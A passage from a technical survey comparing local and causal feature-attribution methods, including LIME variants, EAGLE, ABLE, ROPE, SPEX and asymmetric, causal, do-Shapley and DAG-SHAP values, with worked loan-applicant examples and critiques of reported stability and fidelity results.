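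Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the picture and needs no reference. LIME does need one, so it cannot detect that a black region is important when the reference is black, and its neighbours all lie on the side of the picture that faces the reference. In a small study, ten people rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correctly classified pictures, they rated how well the explanation matched their intuition, and GLIME scored 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For misclassified pictures, they rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and GLIME scored 3.42 and LIME 2.33.

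### Priors and informative queries

Bayesian versions of LIME start with a belief about the attributions and revise it with each answer from the model. If $Z$ holds the neighbours, one per row, $W$ their weights and $y$ the model's scores, the attributions are

$$\hat\phi = V Z^{\top} W y,\qquad V=(Z^{\top}WZ+I)^{-1}$$

The identity matrix $I$ encodes the prior that every attribution is near zero. The matrix $V$ gives the remaining uncertainty in the attributions, so the method can report an interval around each one. If an interval includes zero, the applicant can see that the direction of that attribution is in doubt.

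BayLIME (2021) lets users supply their own prior. A strong prior makes runs agree because it outweighs the random neighbours, but Bouyahia and Kalogeratos point out that an incorrect prior introduces bias, in which case the explanation is stable but wrong.

EAGLE (Expected Active Gain for Local Explanations) uses $V$ to decide which neighbours are worth a query. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, wanted each query to reduce the uncertainty about the attributions as much as possible. They measure uncertainty by entropy and prove that, for a linear surrogate, the best next neighbour is the one with the highest value of

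$$a(z)=\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz$$

The factor $z^{\top}Vz$ is large if the neighbour differs from the applicant in features whose attributions are still uncertain, and $\pi(z)$ is large if the neighbour is close to her.

Suppose the first few neighbours varied the applicant's salary a lot and her savings only a little, so the uncertainty in $V$ is 0.1 for salary and 0.5 for savings. Each feature's value is its change from her application.

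| Candidate | Weight $\pi$ | $z^{\top}Vz$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary changed by 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Savings changed by 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Savings changed by 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

EAGLE queries the second candidate. The third would reveal more about savings if distance didn't matter, but it is too far away. BayesLIME, an earlier Bayesian method that also selects its queries, leaves out the candidate's weight, so it would pick the third.

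In their experiments, Chugh and colleagues began with ten random neighbours. In each round, the program generated 1,000 candidates, queried the model on only the best ten, and updated $V$. It stopped after 500 queries.

Neither $\pi$ nor $V$ depends on the model's answers, so the answers never influence which neighbour comes next. EAGLE spreads its queries well over the features, but it does not search for places where the model behaves unusually or add queries where the scores change sharply.

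The accuracy guarantee also depends on a strong assumption, that the model's scores near the applicant are a linear function plus independent noise. Under this assumption, Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features. But their tests on tabular data used a random forest, whose scores change in steps and contain no noise.

For each data set, they explained 50 cases repeatedly and computed the Jaccard index of the top five features.

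| Data | LIME | BayLIME | GLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.802 |
| German credit | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.775 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.559 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.519 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.920 | 0.825 |

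On the credit data, two runs of LIME share an average of about 3.9 of five features, and two runs of EAGLE share about 4.4. The Bayesian prior alone makes almost no difference, so EAGLE's gain probably comes from how it chooses queries. Tilia, which fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model, scores 0.834 on the COMPAS data, better than EAGLE.

GLIME is the most stable method on ImageNet, as Tan and colleagues would predict, but it is less stable than LIME on every other dataset. One possible reason is that a forest's score stays flat between thresholds, so neighbours very close to the applicant often have the same score as her, which leaves little variation for the surrogate to fit. That cannot explain the result on handwritten digits, where the model was a neural network. These differences between datasets make results on photographs a poor guide to loan applications.

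Chugh and colleagues also used a measure that falls when attributions change sign or rank between runs, which is closer to the concern about contradictory advice. In most cases, EAGLE matched BayesLIME's 500-query result after 60 to 240 queries, depending on the data set. But choosing the queries takes time. With 500 queries on the COMPAS data, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation, compared with 14.6 for BayesLIME and 0.1 for LIME. EAGLE therefore makes most sense when each query is slow or expensive.

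### Following the boundary and the bends

If the refused applicant is far below the threshold, the close neighbours that LIME samples may all be refusals. *ABLE* (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation; Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) looks for the nearest approvals instead. It starts with 150 neighbours very close to the applicant. For each, it searches for a minimal change that flips the decision, and then for a minimal change that flips it back. This yields a pair of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A logistic regression fitted to all the pairs supplies the attributions.

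ABLE searches for flips using adversarial attacks, which were developed to fool classifiers with tiny changes. Three of its four versions need the model's gradients, while the fourth, which uses an attack called HopSkipJump, needs only queries. Khadka and colleagues tested stability on 18 neural networks by adding slight noise to a case and comparing the top five features before and after. The query-only version, the only one an outsider could use, averaged 0.901, above LIME's 0.878 but slightly below GLIME's 0.903, so their claim that every version of ABLE is more stable than the older methods does not hold for this version.

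Its measured fidelity was much higher, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces) of 0.831, against 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. But Khadka and colleagues tested each method on points from its own neighbourhood, and a smaller region is easier for a surrogate to fit. The query-only version also took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME, because it needs repeated queries to find the boundary.

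HF-LIME keeps the neighbourhood around the applicant but uses a nonlinear surrogate. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, sample points by drawing a random direction, then a distance from a distribution that favours short ones. They fit a sum of hinge functions to the model's scores. The hinge $\max(0, x-t)$ is zero up to a knot $t$ and rises linearly after it, so a few hinges can follow a score that is flat up to €30,000 and climbs from there.

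Across five data sets, HF-LIME's prediction error was on average 65 per cent lower than LIME's. LEMON, an older method that uses the same sampling but an ordinary linear surrogate, cut the error by 47 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from where the neighbours are sampled. On credit data with a random forest and the default width, the errors were 0.320 for LIME, 0.145 for LEMON and 0.090 for HF-LIME.

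Shrestha and colleagues call HF-LIME more stable because its error varies less from case to case. They did not test whether the attributions agree between runs or between similar people. A flexible surrogate could make agreement less likely, since it has more ways to fit the same few hundred neighbours. HF-LIME also merges all the hinges of a feature into one attribution, so the applicant can't see the salary at which the slope changes.

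### Realistic neighbours

Like LIME, all the methods so far assume that the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is relevant to the person in question. The surrogate's slope for age may depend partly on the model's score for the 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The bank's model was never trained on anyone like that, so nothing in its training ensured a sensible score. Any method that relies on unrealistic inputs can give misleading explanations if the model behaves differently on them than on real ones.

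MeLIME trains a generator on real data and draws neighbours from it. The generator may be a density estimate, which centres a narrow probability distribution on each real record, or a neural network that compresses records and reconstructs them. MeLIME keeps adding neighbours until the attributions stop changing. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that setting up MeLIME requires domain knowledge, for instance to choose a generator that suits the data.

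MAPLE, from 2018, uses real records. It grows a random forest to predict the black box's scores, then weights each record by how often the trees sort it into the same leaf (the group at the end of a branch) as the applicant. A record that shares her leaf in 80 of 100 trees gets a much larger weight than one that shares it in five. A linear regression on the weighted records supplies the attributions. Two applicants who differ only in something the model ignores will usually still share most leaves, however large the difference, because splitting on it does little to improve the trees' predictions. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) say the advantage of such methods is that they use information from the whole data set, which LIME discards.

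DLIME also fits its surrogate to real records, grouped by clustering. It should give the same explanation every time, yet Chugh and colleagues measured a Jaccard index of only 0.121 on the German credit data. Their test must have let something vary, perhaps the clustering, so the figure is weak evidence of how stable DLIME is when used as its developers intended. CALIME generates neighbours from estimated causal relations between the features, so it is not graph-free.

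Realistic neighbours also have a drawback, because they cannot show which of two features a model uses when the two are always equal in the data. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, imagine a model that uses only the second of two such features and an explanation that mentions only the first. The explanation predicts every decision on real data correctly, although it names the wrong feature. A linear surrogate has the same problem, since it can divide the weight between the two features in any proportion without changing its predictions. Identifying the right feature would require a neighbour in which the two differ, which a good generator never produces.

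### Reporting a set of features

An explanation can also list the features that were enough for the decision, without giving them coefficients. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) define a sufficient input subset as a small set of features that would lead the model to the same decision if every other feature were missing. They replace each missing feature with its average.

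The method needs a score that is high when the model makes the decision being explained. For the refused applicant, this refusal score is one minus her score, or 0.58. With scores given to two decimals, the bank refuses anyone whose refusal score is 0.51 or more. Suppose she has three features, and the model gives these refusal scores when only some of them keep her values.

| Features kept | Refusal score |
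|---|---|
| Salary, debts, housing | 0.58 |
| Salary, debts | 0.57 |
| Salary, housing | 0.50 |
| Debts, housing | 0.48 |
| Salary | 0.49 |
| Debts | 0.47 |
| Housing | 0.42 |
| None | 0.40 |

The procedure first removes features one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least. It removes housing first, because salary and debts together give 0.57, the highest score for any two features. It removes debts next, since salary alone gives 0.49, and then salary. The procedure then puts the features back in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. Salary alone falls short, but salary and debts together reach it, so these two form the subset. The procedure then replaces both with averages and looks for another subset among the remaining features. Housing alone gives only 0.42, so the search ends.

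The method keeps removing features until none are left, because the score can fall below the threshold and rise again along the way. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from the final subset drops the score below the threshold, and that replacing the features in all the subsets with averages changes the decision. If the average applicant would also be refused, the method returns nothing, because none of this applicant's features stands out as the reason.

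One pass over $p$ features takes $p(p+1)/2$ queries, which is 210 for 20 features and about 500,000 for a text of 1,000 words. The method uses no random sampling, so a second run gives the same answer. Similar people may still get different subsets, because a tiny difference in one score can change the order of removal. The averages also reintroduce unrealistic inputs, since an average salary may not fit the rest of an application.

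Carter and colleagues tested whether the subsets were short and meaningful, but not whether they were stable. For 422 neural networks that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA, the subsets matched known binding patterns better than explanations from LIME and several other methods did. In another test, on reviews and handwritten digits, a subset that was enough for one neural network was usually not enough for another of similar accuracy, which suggests that the subsets reflect the individual model and not just the data.

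### Trained selectors

A trained selector is a neural network that learns to pick the important features for any input. Once trained, it explains a new case in a single step. L2X (Learning to Explain) picks a fixed number of features that together carry as much information as possible about the model's output. INVASE lets the number vary from case to case and penalizes each feature it selects.

AIM, the method of Vo and colleagues, trains three networks together. For a text $x$, the selector gives each word a probability of staying. The program draws a mask $z$ from these probabilities, with 1 for each word that stays, and asks the black box to classify what is left. The explainer produces a table $W_x$ with one attribution for every word and class, and the third network, $G$, guesses the original classification from the remaining words. Training minimises

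$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(\tilde y,\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_x^{\top}z))\bigr]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{CE}(y,\ G(z\odot x))\bigr]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert W_x\rVert_{2,1}\bigr]$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for assigning low probability to the right class, $z\odot x$ is the masked text, $\tilde y$ is the black box's answer to it, and $y$ is its answer to the full text. The first term makes the attributions predict how the black box classifies shortened texts. The second makes the selector keep words that are enough to recover the original decision. The third pushes all the attributions of an unimportant word to zero at once, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

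On film reviews, the black box gave the ten words selected by AIM the same label as the full review 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for L2X and 79.0 per cent for LIME. Thirty students who saw only the ten words judged the reviews correctly 90 per cent of the time with AIM and 84 per cent with LIME, excluding reviews they found neutral. AIM took 11 minutes on this data set, while LIME, which starts afresh for each review, took more than nine hours.

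Vo and colleagues measured stability by comparing the explanations of similar reviews. The selected words overlapped by 6.1 per cent with AIM, 4.5 per cent with L2X and 1.4 per cent with LIME. All three figures are low, partly because two reviews rarely use the same words. AIM may have scored highest because it found words that matter to the black box in many reviews, or simply because it is one smooth function of the text and so gives similar reviews similar explanations. A smooth function would do this even where the black box changes its answer abruptly.

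### Training against shifts

Lakkaraju and colleagues built their method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations), for explanations that should survive a change in the data, such as a move from one hospital to another. It explains a whole model, or each of several clusters of similar cases, so the refused applicant would receive the explanation for her cluster. ROPE chooses the surrogate $E$ that minimises

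$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $B$ is the black box, $\ell$ measures their disagreement, and $\Delta$ contains small shifts that mostly affect only a few features. For every record, training looks for the shift that makes the surrogate most wrong and then corrects the surrogate there.

This deals with the two features that are always equal, because a shift in one of them separates the two, and the surrogate that names the wrong feature then makes errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the quantity above is at most $\varepsilon$, then changing one feature by an allowed amount changes the outputs of the surrogate and the black box by amounts that differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average. However, many of the shifted records are again unrealistic.

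With a linear surrogate, the search for the worst shift uses the slope of the disagreement, which depends on the black box's slope. Someone without access to the model's internals would have to estimate that slope with extra queries. The rule-based version tries a sample of shifts and needs only the black box's outputs.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE, LIME and SHAP on real changes of population. They fitted explanations to bail cases from one US state, pupils from one school district and patients from one county, and then applied them to another state, district and county. LIME's fidelity fell by 15 to 19 per cent, SHAP's by 12 to 18 per cent and ROPE's by 7 per cent or less. A small fall does not guarantee high fidelity, though. On the school data, a single linear ROPE surrogate lost nothing, but its fidelity was 0.57 from the start, the same as LIME's after it fell from 0.68. The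 ROPE version with a set of rules for each cluster had higher fidelity and lost little of it, going from 0.73 to 0.71.

Resisting shifts is also different from requiring a feature's effect to have a consistent direction. If a feature has a positive slope in one environment and a negative slope in another, with the same spread and noise in both, the line with the smallest worst-case error has a slope halfway between the two, whereas LINEX gives the feature a coefficient of zero.

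### Language models

For language models, recent work has concentrated on words that act together. SPEX (Spectral Explainer), by Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, hides many different combinations of words, records the model's output for each, and describes the output as

$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here $m$ marks the words that remain, each $k$ is a group of words, $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of words in the group that remain, and $F(k)$ is the group's coefficient. A thousand words form $2^{1000}$ groups, so SPEX assumes that only a few small groups matter and finds them with a technique from error-correcting codes.

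Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates it 0.9 for positive sentiment, 0.1 without "never", 0.3 without "fails", and 0.7 without either. The word "never" then raises the rating by 0.8 if "fails" is present and lowers it by 0.4 if it is not. A method that drops features with changing signs might drop "never", even though the sign changes because the two words form a double negative. SPEX gives the pair a coefficient of 0.3, which is larger in magnitude than either word's own coefficient.

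SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score each word separately. Kang and colleagues measured fidelity, agreement with human annotations, and the effect of removing the top words, but not whether the explanations are stable. With their settings, a text of 1,000 words needs roughly 38,000 calls to the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) is designed to find the same kind of groups with fewer calls.

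### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs besides queries | Stability it targets |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Nothing | Same features in repeated runs |
| GLIME | A sampling distribution suited to the data | Same features in repeated runs |
| BayLIME | A prior belief about the attributions | Same attributions in repeated runs |
| EAGLE | Nothing | Same features in repeated runs |
| ABLE, query-only version | Nothing | Same features after slight noise |
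| HF-LIME | Nothing | Similar fidelity from case to case |
| MeLIME | Training data and a generator | Attributions that settle as realistic neighbours accumulate |
| MAPLE | Training data | Similar explanations for people the forest groups together |
| Sufficient input subsets | Average value of each feature | Identical result in repeated runs |
| AIM | Training data and three neural networks | Same words for similar texts |
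| ROPE | Training data; slopes for linear surrogates | Fidelity after the population changes |
| SPEX | Nothing | None; it targets fidelity when words are hidden |

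## The case for using a causal graph

LIME, LINEX and most other graph-free methods treat the features of an application as separate. They change some features, leave the rest alone, and record how the score changes. Heskes and colleagues object that features influence one another in reality. Longer schooling tends to raise a person's salary, and a higher salary leaves more to save. An explanation without these links may correctly show which features the model responds to, but it doesn't show how those features came about.

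Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from a time trend, the season and the weather. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Heskes and colleagues cite norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. On that view, the two days need different explanations.

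Marginal averages also give no credit to a feature that acts only through others, like salary in the bank model that used only housing.

### Two features in a chain

A small example shows how the methods differ. A lender records each applicant's years of education, $X_1$, and salary, $X_2$, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Education influences salary, with each extra unit of education raising the expected salary by 0.8 units. The lender's model ignores education and returns the salary as its score. An applicant is one unit above average on both features, so her score is 1, while the average score is 0. Each Shapley method divides this difference of 1 between education and salary.

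A linear surrogate has a slope of 0 for education and 1 for salary. It matches the model exactly at every possible input, so more queries, realistic neighbours or LINEX's environments would not change it. Marginal Shapley values are also 0 for education and 1 for salary.

Conditional Shapley values do give education some credit. Among people with her education, the average score is 0.8. If the method reveals education first, education therefore gets 0.8 and salary the remaining 0.2. If it reveals salary first, salary gets 1 and education gets 0. The averages are

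$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.8)+\tfrac12(0)=0.4,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(1)=0.6$$

Suppose the lender switches to a model that returns education instead. People with her salary have an average education of 0.8, so the conditional Shapley values are 0.6 for education and 0.4 for salary. Salary gets credit even though the model doesn't use it and a pay rise cannot give anyone more education.

Supporters of causal graphs accept the 0.4 for education under the first model, because education raises salaries, but reject the 0.4 for salary under the second, because the influence would have to run from salary to education. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so one can tell them apart only by knowing the arrow's direction.

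### Revealing causes before effects

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) starts from the axioms that only the ordinary Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and the average score. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of the individual models' attributions. Nullity gives zero to a feature that never changes the expected score. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that always change the expected score by the same amount.

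Frye and colleagues drop symmetry. If one feature completely determines another, both carry the same information about the score, and symmetry forces an even split. Someone who knows which is the cause may want to give it all the credit. Without symmetry, the orders in which the method reveals features no longer need equal weights:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i)-v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

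Here $\pi$ is an order, $w(\pi)$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The expected score $v$ uses conditional averages. To favour root causes, the user gives zero weight to every order in which an effect comes before its known cause. In the lender's chain, that leaves only the order with education first, so the attributions are (0.8, 0.2) for the model that returns salary and (1, 0) for the model that returns education.

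The method accepts any amount of causal knowledge. A lender who knows only that age comes before education can enforce that one rule and weight the remaining orders equally. With no rules, the result is the ordinary conditional Shapley value.

Frye and colleagues tested this on US census data, with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. They then averaged the attributions over many people to measure how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. Sex contributed relatively little under ordinary Shapley values, but more than any other feature under asymmetric values, about 3 per cent of the accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the model uses these. Marginal averages would not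 show this effect, which a lender checking for discrimination would want to know about.

Reversing the order answers another question about discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department, so that 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women got in. In a second version, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record. They revealed department before gender, so gender got credit only for what department did not already explain. Gender's attribution was close to zero in the first version and clearly above zero in the second. Someone still has to decide whether choice of department is a fair reason for different outcomes, because the method cannot determine this.

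Asymmetric Shapley values can change substantially when a user adds an arrow that represents no influence. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The average output is one half, so when the model returns 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature one quarter. If a user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, asymmetric Shapley values use only the order that starts with the first feature. Knowing that feature alone leaves the expected output at one half, so the first feature gets zero and the second gets one half.

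### Intervening instead of observing

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the expected score. Their causal Shapley values use

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The method intervenes to set the features in $S$ to the applicant's values, then averages the model's score $f$ over the resulting values of the other features. For the model that returns salary, do(education = 1) raises the expected salary to 0.8, just as observing education = 1 did, so the attributions are again (0.4, 0.6). For the model that returns education, do(salary = 1) leaves expected education at 0, so education gets all the credit whichever feature is set first, and the attributions are (1, 0).

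| Method | Model returns salary | Model returns education |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes of a linear surrogate | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.4, 0.6 | 1, 0 |

Each pair gives education first and salary second.

Causal Shapley values also separate direct from indirect effects. When the method reveals a feature, it first puts the applicant's value into the model without changing the distribution of the unrevealed features. The change in the expected score is the direct effect. It then updates that distribution to reflect the intervention, and the further change is the indirect effect. With the model that returns salary, entering the applicant's education changes nothing, so its direct effect is 0. Updating the salary distribution adds 0.8 if education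 is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so the average indirect effect is 0.4. The applicant would learn that her education raised her score only through her salary.

To use the method, Heskes and colleagues sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For the bike rentals, they put the trend first, then the two seasonal features, then the four weather features. The user doesn't need to draw arrows inside a group, but has to state whether its features are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if they influence one another.

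That choice can change the explanation. If wealthy parents accounted for the whole correlation between education and salary, do(education = 1) would not change salaries, and the model that returns salary would have attributions of (0, 1). If education and salary influenced each other, the attributions would be (0.4, 0.6). Asymmetric values cannot distinguish these cases, because with no order between the two features they are (0.4, 0.6) in both.

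Heskes and colleagues also prove that marginal Shapley values are the special case in which all features form one group with hidden common causes, and that conditional Shapley values are the case in which all features in that group influence one another. An explanation meant to describe influence in the world therefore rests on a causal assumption even when the graph is omitted. The user may not have noticed this assumption, and it is usually less plausible than the assumption that age comes before education. Bucur (2025), who helped develop the method, recommends using whatever causal information is available, including partial graphs and estimates of how strong the influences are.

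For the two days with similar temperatures, causal Shapley values attributed the predictions to both season and temperature and gave the two days different explanations. Asymmetric values attributed almost everything to season. Heskes and colleagues find the causal values the most natural, but the data contain no correct attribution to compare them with, and they leave the question of whether users agree to future studies. They also concede that asymmetric values may fit better when events follow a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the first cause.

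*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020), which also takes a causal approach, raises the related objection that causal Shapley values can credit the middle variable of a chain when only the first should contribute. For example, if education determined salary exactly, the applicant's education and salary would each be credited with 0.5, although her salary added nothing of its own. Asymmetric Shapley values would be 1 for education and 0 for salary.

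### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values explain the model's score. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed do-Shapley values to explain the outcome itself, such as whether a borrower repays. In Jung and colleagues' own example, a loyal customer is about to leave a video streaming service, and the company wants to know how much its advertising, sales calls and discounts each contribute. The expected score becomes an expected outcome $Y$:

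$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Suppose repayment in the lender's chain depends only on education, perhaps because educated borrowers keep their jobs in a recession. Suppose also that one more unit of education raises repayment by one unit. The do-Shapley values are then (1, 0), while the causal Shapley values for the model that returns salary are still (0.4, 0.6). The model predicts repayment from salary because salary carries information about education. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that this difference also affects how the two methods treat suppressors.

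Explaining the outcome requires more causal knowledge. The user needs a complete graph, with hidden common causes marked, and every intervention in the calculation must be identifiable, which means that the graph and the recorded data together determine its effect. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate this with age, education, seniority and salary. To find how a degree affects salaries, one cannot simply compare people with and without degrees, because their ages may differ. One compares people of the same age and then averages over all ages:

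$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(\text{education}=e)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{age}}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid e,\text{age}]\bigr]$$

This works because the records include age. When a common cause is missing from the records, several different effects may fit the same data.

| Method | What it explains | Causal knowledge it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | The model's score | Any partial order of the features |
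| Causal Shapley values | The model's score | An order of groups, and whether hidden common causes or mutual influence link the features in each group |
| do-Shapley values | The outcome, or the model's score | A complete graph with hidden common causes marked, in which every intervention used is identifiable |

All three also need enough data to estimate how the features vary together, which an outsider who can only query the model doesn't have.

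Even with a perfect graph, do-Shapley values explain a borrower's expected outcome, not her actual one. If a borrower with her features is expected to repay €9,500 and she repays €8,000, the values explain the difference between €9,500 and the average borrower's repayment. Parafita and colleagues prove that a separate noise term can account for the remaining €1,500 shortfall, provided that no hidden cause affects both the outcome and a feature, and that the noise is added to the expected outcome.

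### Making do-Shapley values practical

Jung and colleagues' approach was hard to apply to large graphs because each subset of features may need its own formula, like the one for education, and its own fitted models. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets. Parafita and colleagues instead fit one simulator of the data, which generates each variable from random noise and its direct causes in the graph. To estimate the effect of an intervention, they overwrite the chosen features and let the simulator generate the rest.

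A simulator that has the right causal graph and reproduces the distribution of the data gives the correct value for any identifiable effect, even if its inner workings are wrong. This is because an identifiable effect depends only on the graph and that distribution. The simulator can include hidden common causes, as long as the effects remain identifiable.

Parafita and colleagues tested their method on an artificial system whose true values they could calculate, training several kinds of simulator on data from it. They ran the test 30 times, explaining 1,000 cases each time. The simulators that matched the data best also had the smallest errors in the Shapley values, and linear simulators did worse. Marginal Shapley values differed clearly from the true do-Shapley values, as expected, since they measure something else. All the simulators received the true graph, so the test shows how well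 the method works when the graph is correct. Parafita and colleagues say their method is sensitive to errors in the graph.

They also found a way to skip many of the subsets. In a chain from $A$ to $B$ to the outcome, setting $B$ blocks any effect of $A$ on the outcome. Intervening on both therefore has the same effect as intervening on $B$ alone, so the program doesn't need to simulate it separately. In large random graphs where each possible arrow had a 10 per cent chance of existing, this eliminated close to 90 per cent of the interventions. The shortcut saves less time when the program samples only a few of the possible orders. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, explaining one case took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 minutes without it.

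The shortcut works only when some features affect the outcome solely through others. If a model takes every feature as a direct input, no feature can block another's path, and the program has to simulate every subset it encounters. A bank's scoring model often uses every field on the form, so the shortcut helps more with explaining repayment than with explaining the score.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into an exact calculation. The method groups all subsets of features whose interventions must have the same effect and evaluates each group once. If 20 features form a single chain, there are 21 groups, one for each feature and one for the empty set. If all 20 influence the outcome directly, every subset is its own group, so grouping saves no evaluations. On graphs learned from real data sets, the number of groups was usually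 well below the maximum.

Witter and colleagues also made it easier to find out whether do-Shapley values can be calculated. Previously, a user had to check each subset as it came up, and a single failure could invalidate hours of work. They proved that if the effect of intervening on each feature alone is identifiable, so are the effects of intervening on all combinations. With 20 features, a user can therefore run 20 checks before training instead of up to a million during the calculation.

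### Intervening on arrows

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that the earlier methods divide credit badly because they set a whole feature at once. For example, when causal Shapley values reveal the applicant's salary before her education, salary gets credit for the part that her education produced. Their method, DAG-SHAP, sets the value that travels along a single arrow and leaves the feature's other arrows unchanged. It reveals the arrows one by one, always revealing those into a feature before those out of it. A feature's attribution is the total credit for its outgoing arrows.

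In the lender's chain, with the model that returns salary, the arrow from education to salary raises the expected score to 0.8, and the arrow from salary to the score then raises it to 1. DAG-SHAP therefore gives education 0.8 and salary 0.2, the same as asymmetric values.

The two methods differ when features work together. Suppose that the model multiplies education by salary, and that salary equals education plus a part of its own. All three quantities start at 0. The applicant has an education of 1 and a salary of 2, so her score is 2. Asymmetric values reveal education first, which raises salary to 1 and the score to 1. The rest of her salary raises the score to 2, so the attributions are (1, 1). DAG-SHAP averages over three possible orders of the arrows:

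| Order of the arrows | Education → salary | Education → score | Salary → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education → salary, education → score, salary → score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Education → salary, salary → score, education → score | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Education → score, education → salary, salary → score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Education gets 4/3 and salary 2/3. In the second order, education's direct effect comes last, after the applicant's full salary is in place, so education gets credit for multiplying all of it. Asymmetric values do not include that case.

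Sun and colleagues' example overstates the difference between DAG-SHAP and causal Shapley values. The score in the example is the larger of two features, education and salary. For an education of 1 and a salary of 2, they report attributions to education and salary of (0.75, 1.25) for causal Shapley values and (1.5, 0.5) for DAG-SHAP. But they start from a score of zero and then draw the part of salary that doesn't depend on education at random. If that part also starts at zero, the attributions are (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1). DAG-SHAP still gives education more credit than causal Shapley values do, but no longer more than it gives salary.

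Sun and colleagues measured how far each method's attributions were from a benchmark. The figures below are average absolute errors for neural networks trained on artificial data, census data and a survey of young men's wages.

| Method | Artificial data | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
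| Causal Shapley values | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

These results are weak evidence that DAG-SHAP is more accurate. Sun and colleagues made the benchmark by taking the same graph they gave to DAG-SHAP and splitting its features into copies, each with only one outgoing arrow. They then calculated asymmetric values on the split graph and added up the values of each feature's copies. DAG-SHAP also credits each arrow separately, so the benchmark assumes DAG-SHAP's definition of a correct answer, and the errors mostly measure how far the other methods depart from that definition. Marginal Shapley values, which use no graph, were closer to the benchmark than causal Shapley values on two of the three data sets.

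DAG-SHAP needs the complete causal graph, which must have no loops, and a model of how each feature depends on its direct causes. On a graph with 100 features and 200 arrows, a calculation using 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 parallel threads.

### From dozens of features to thousands

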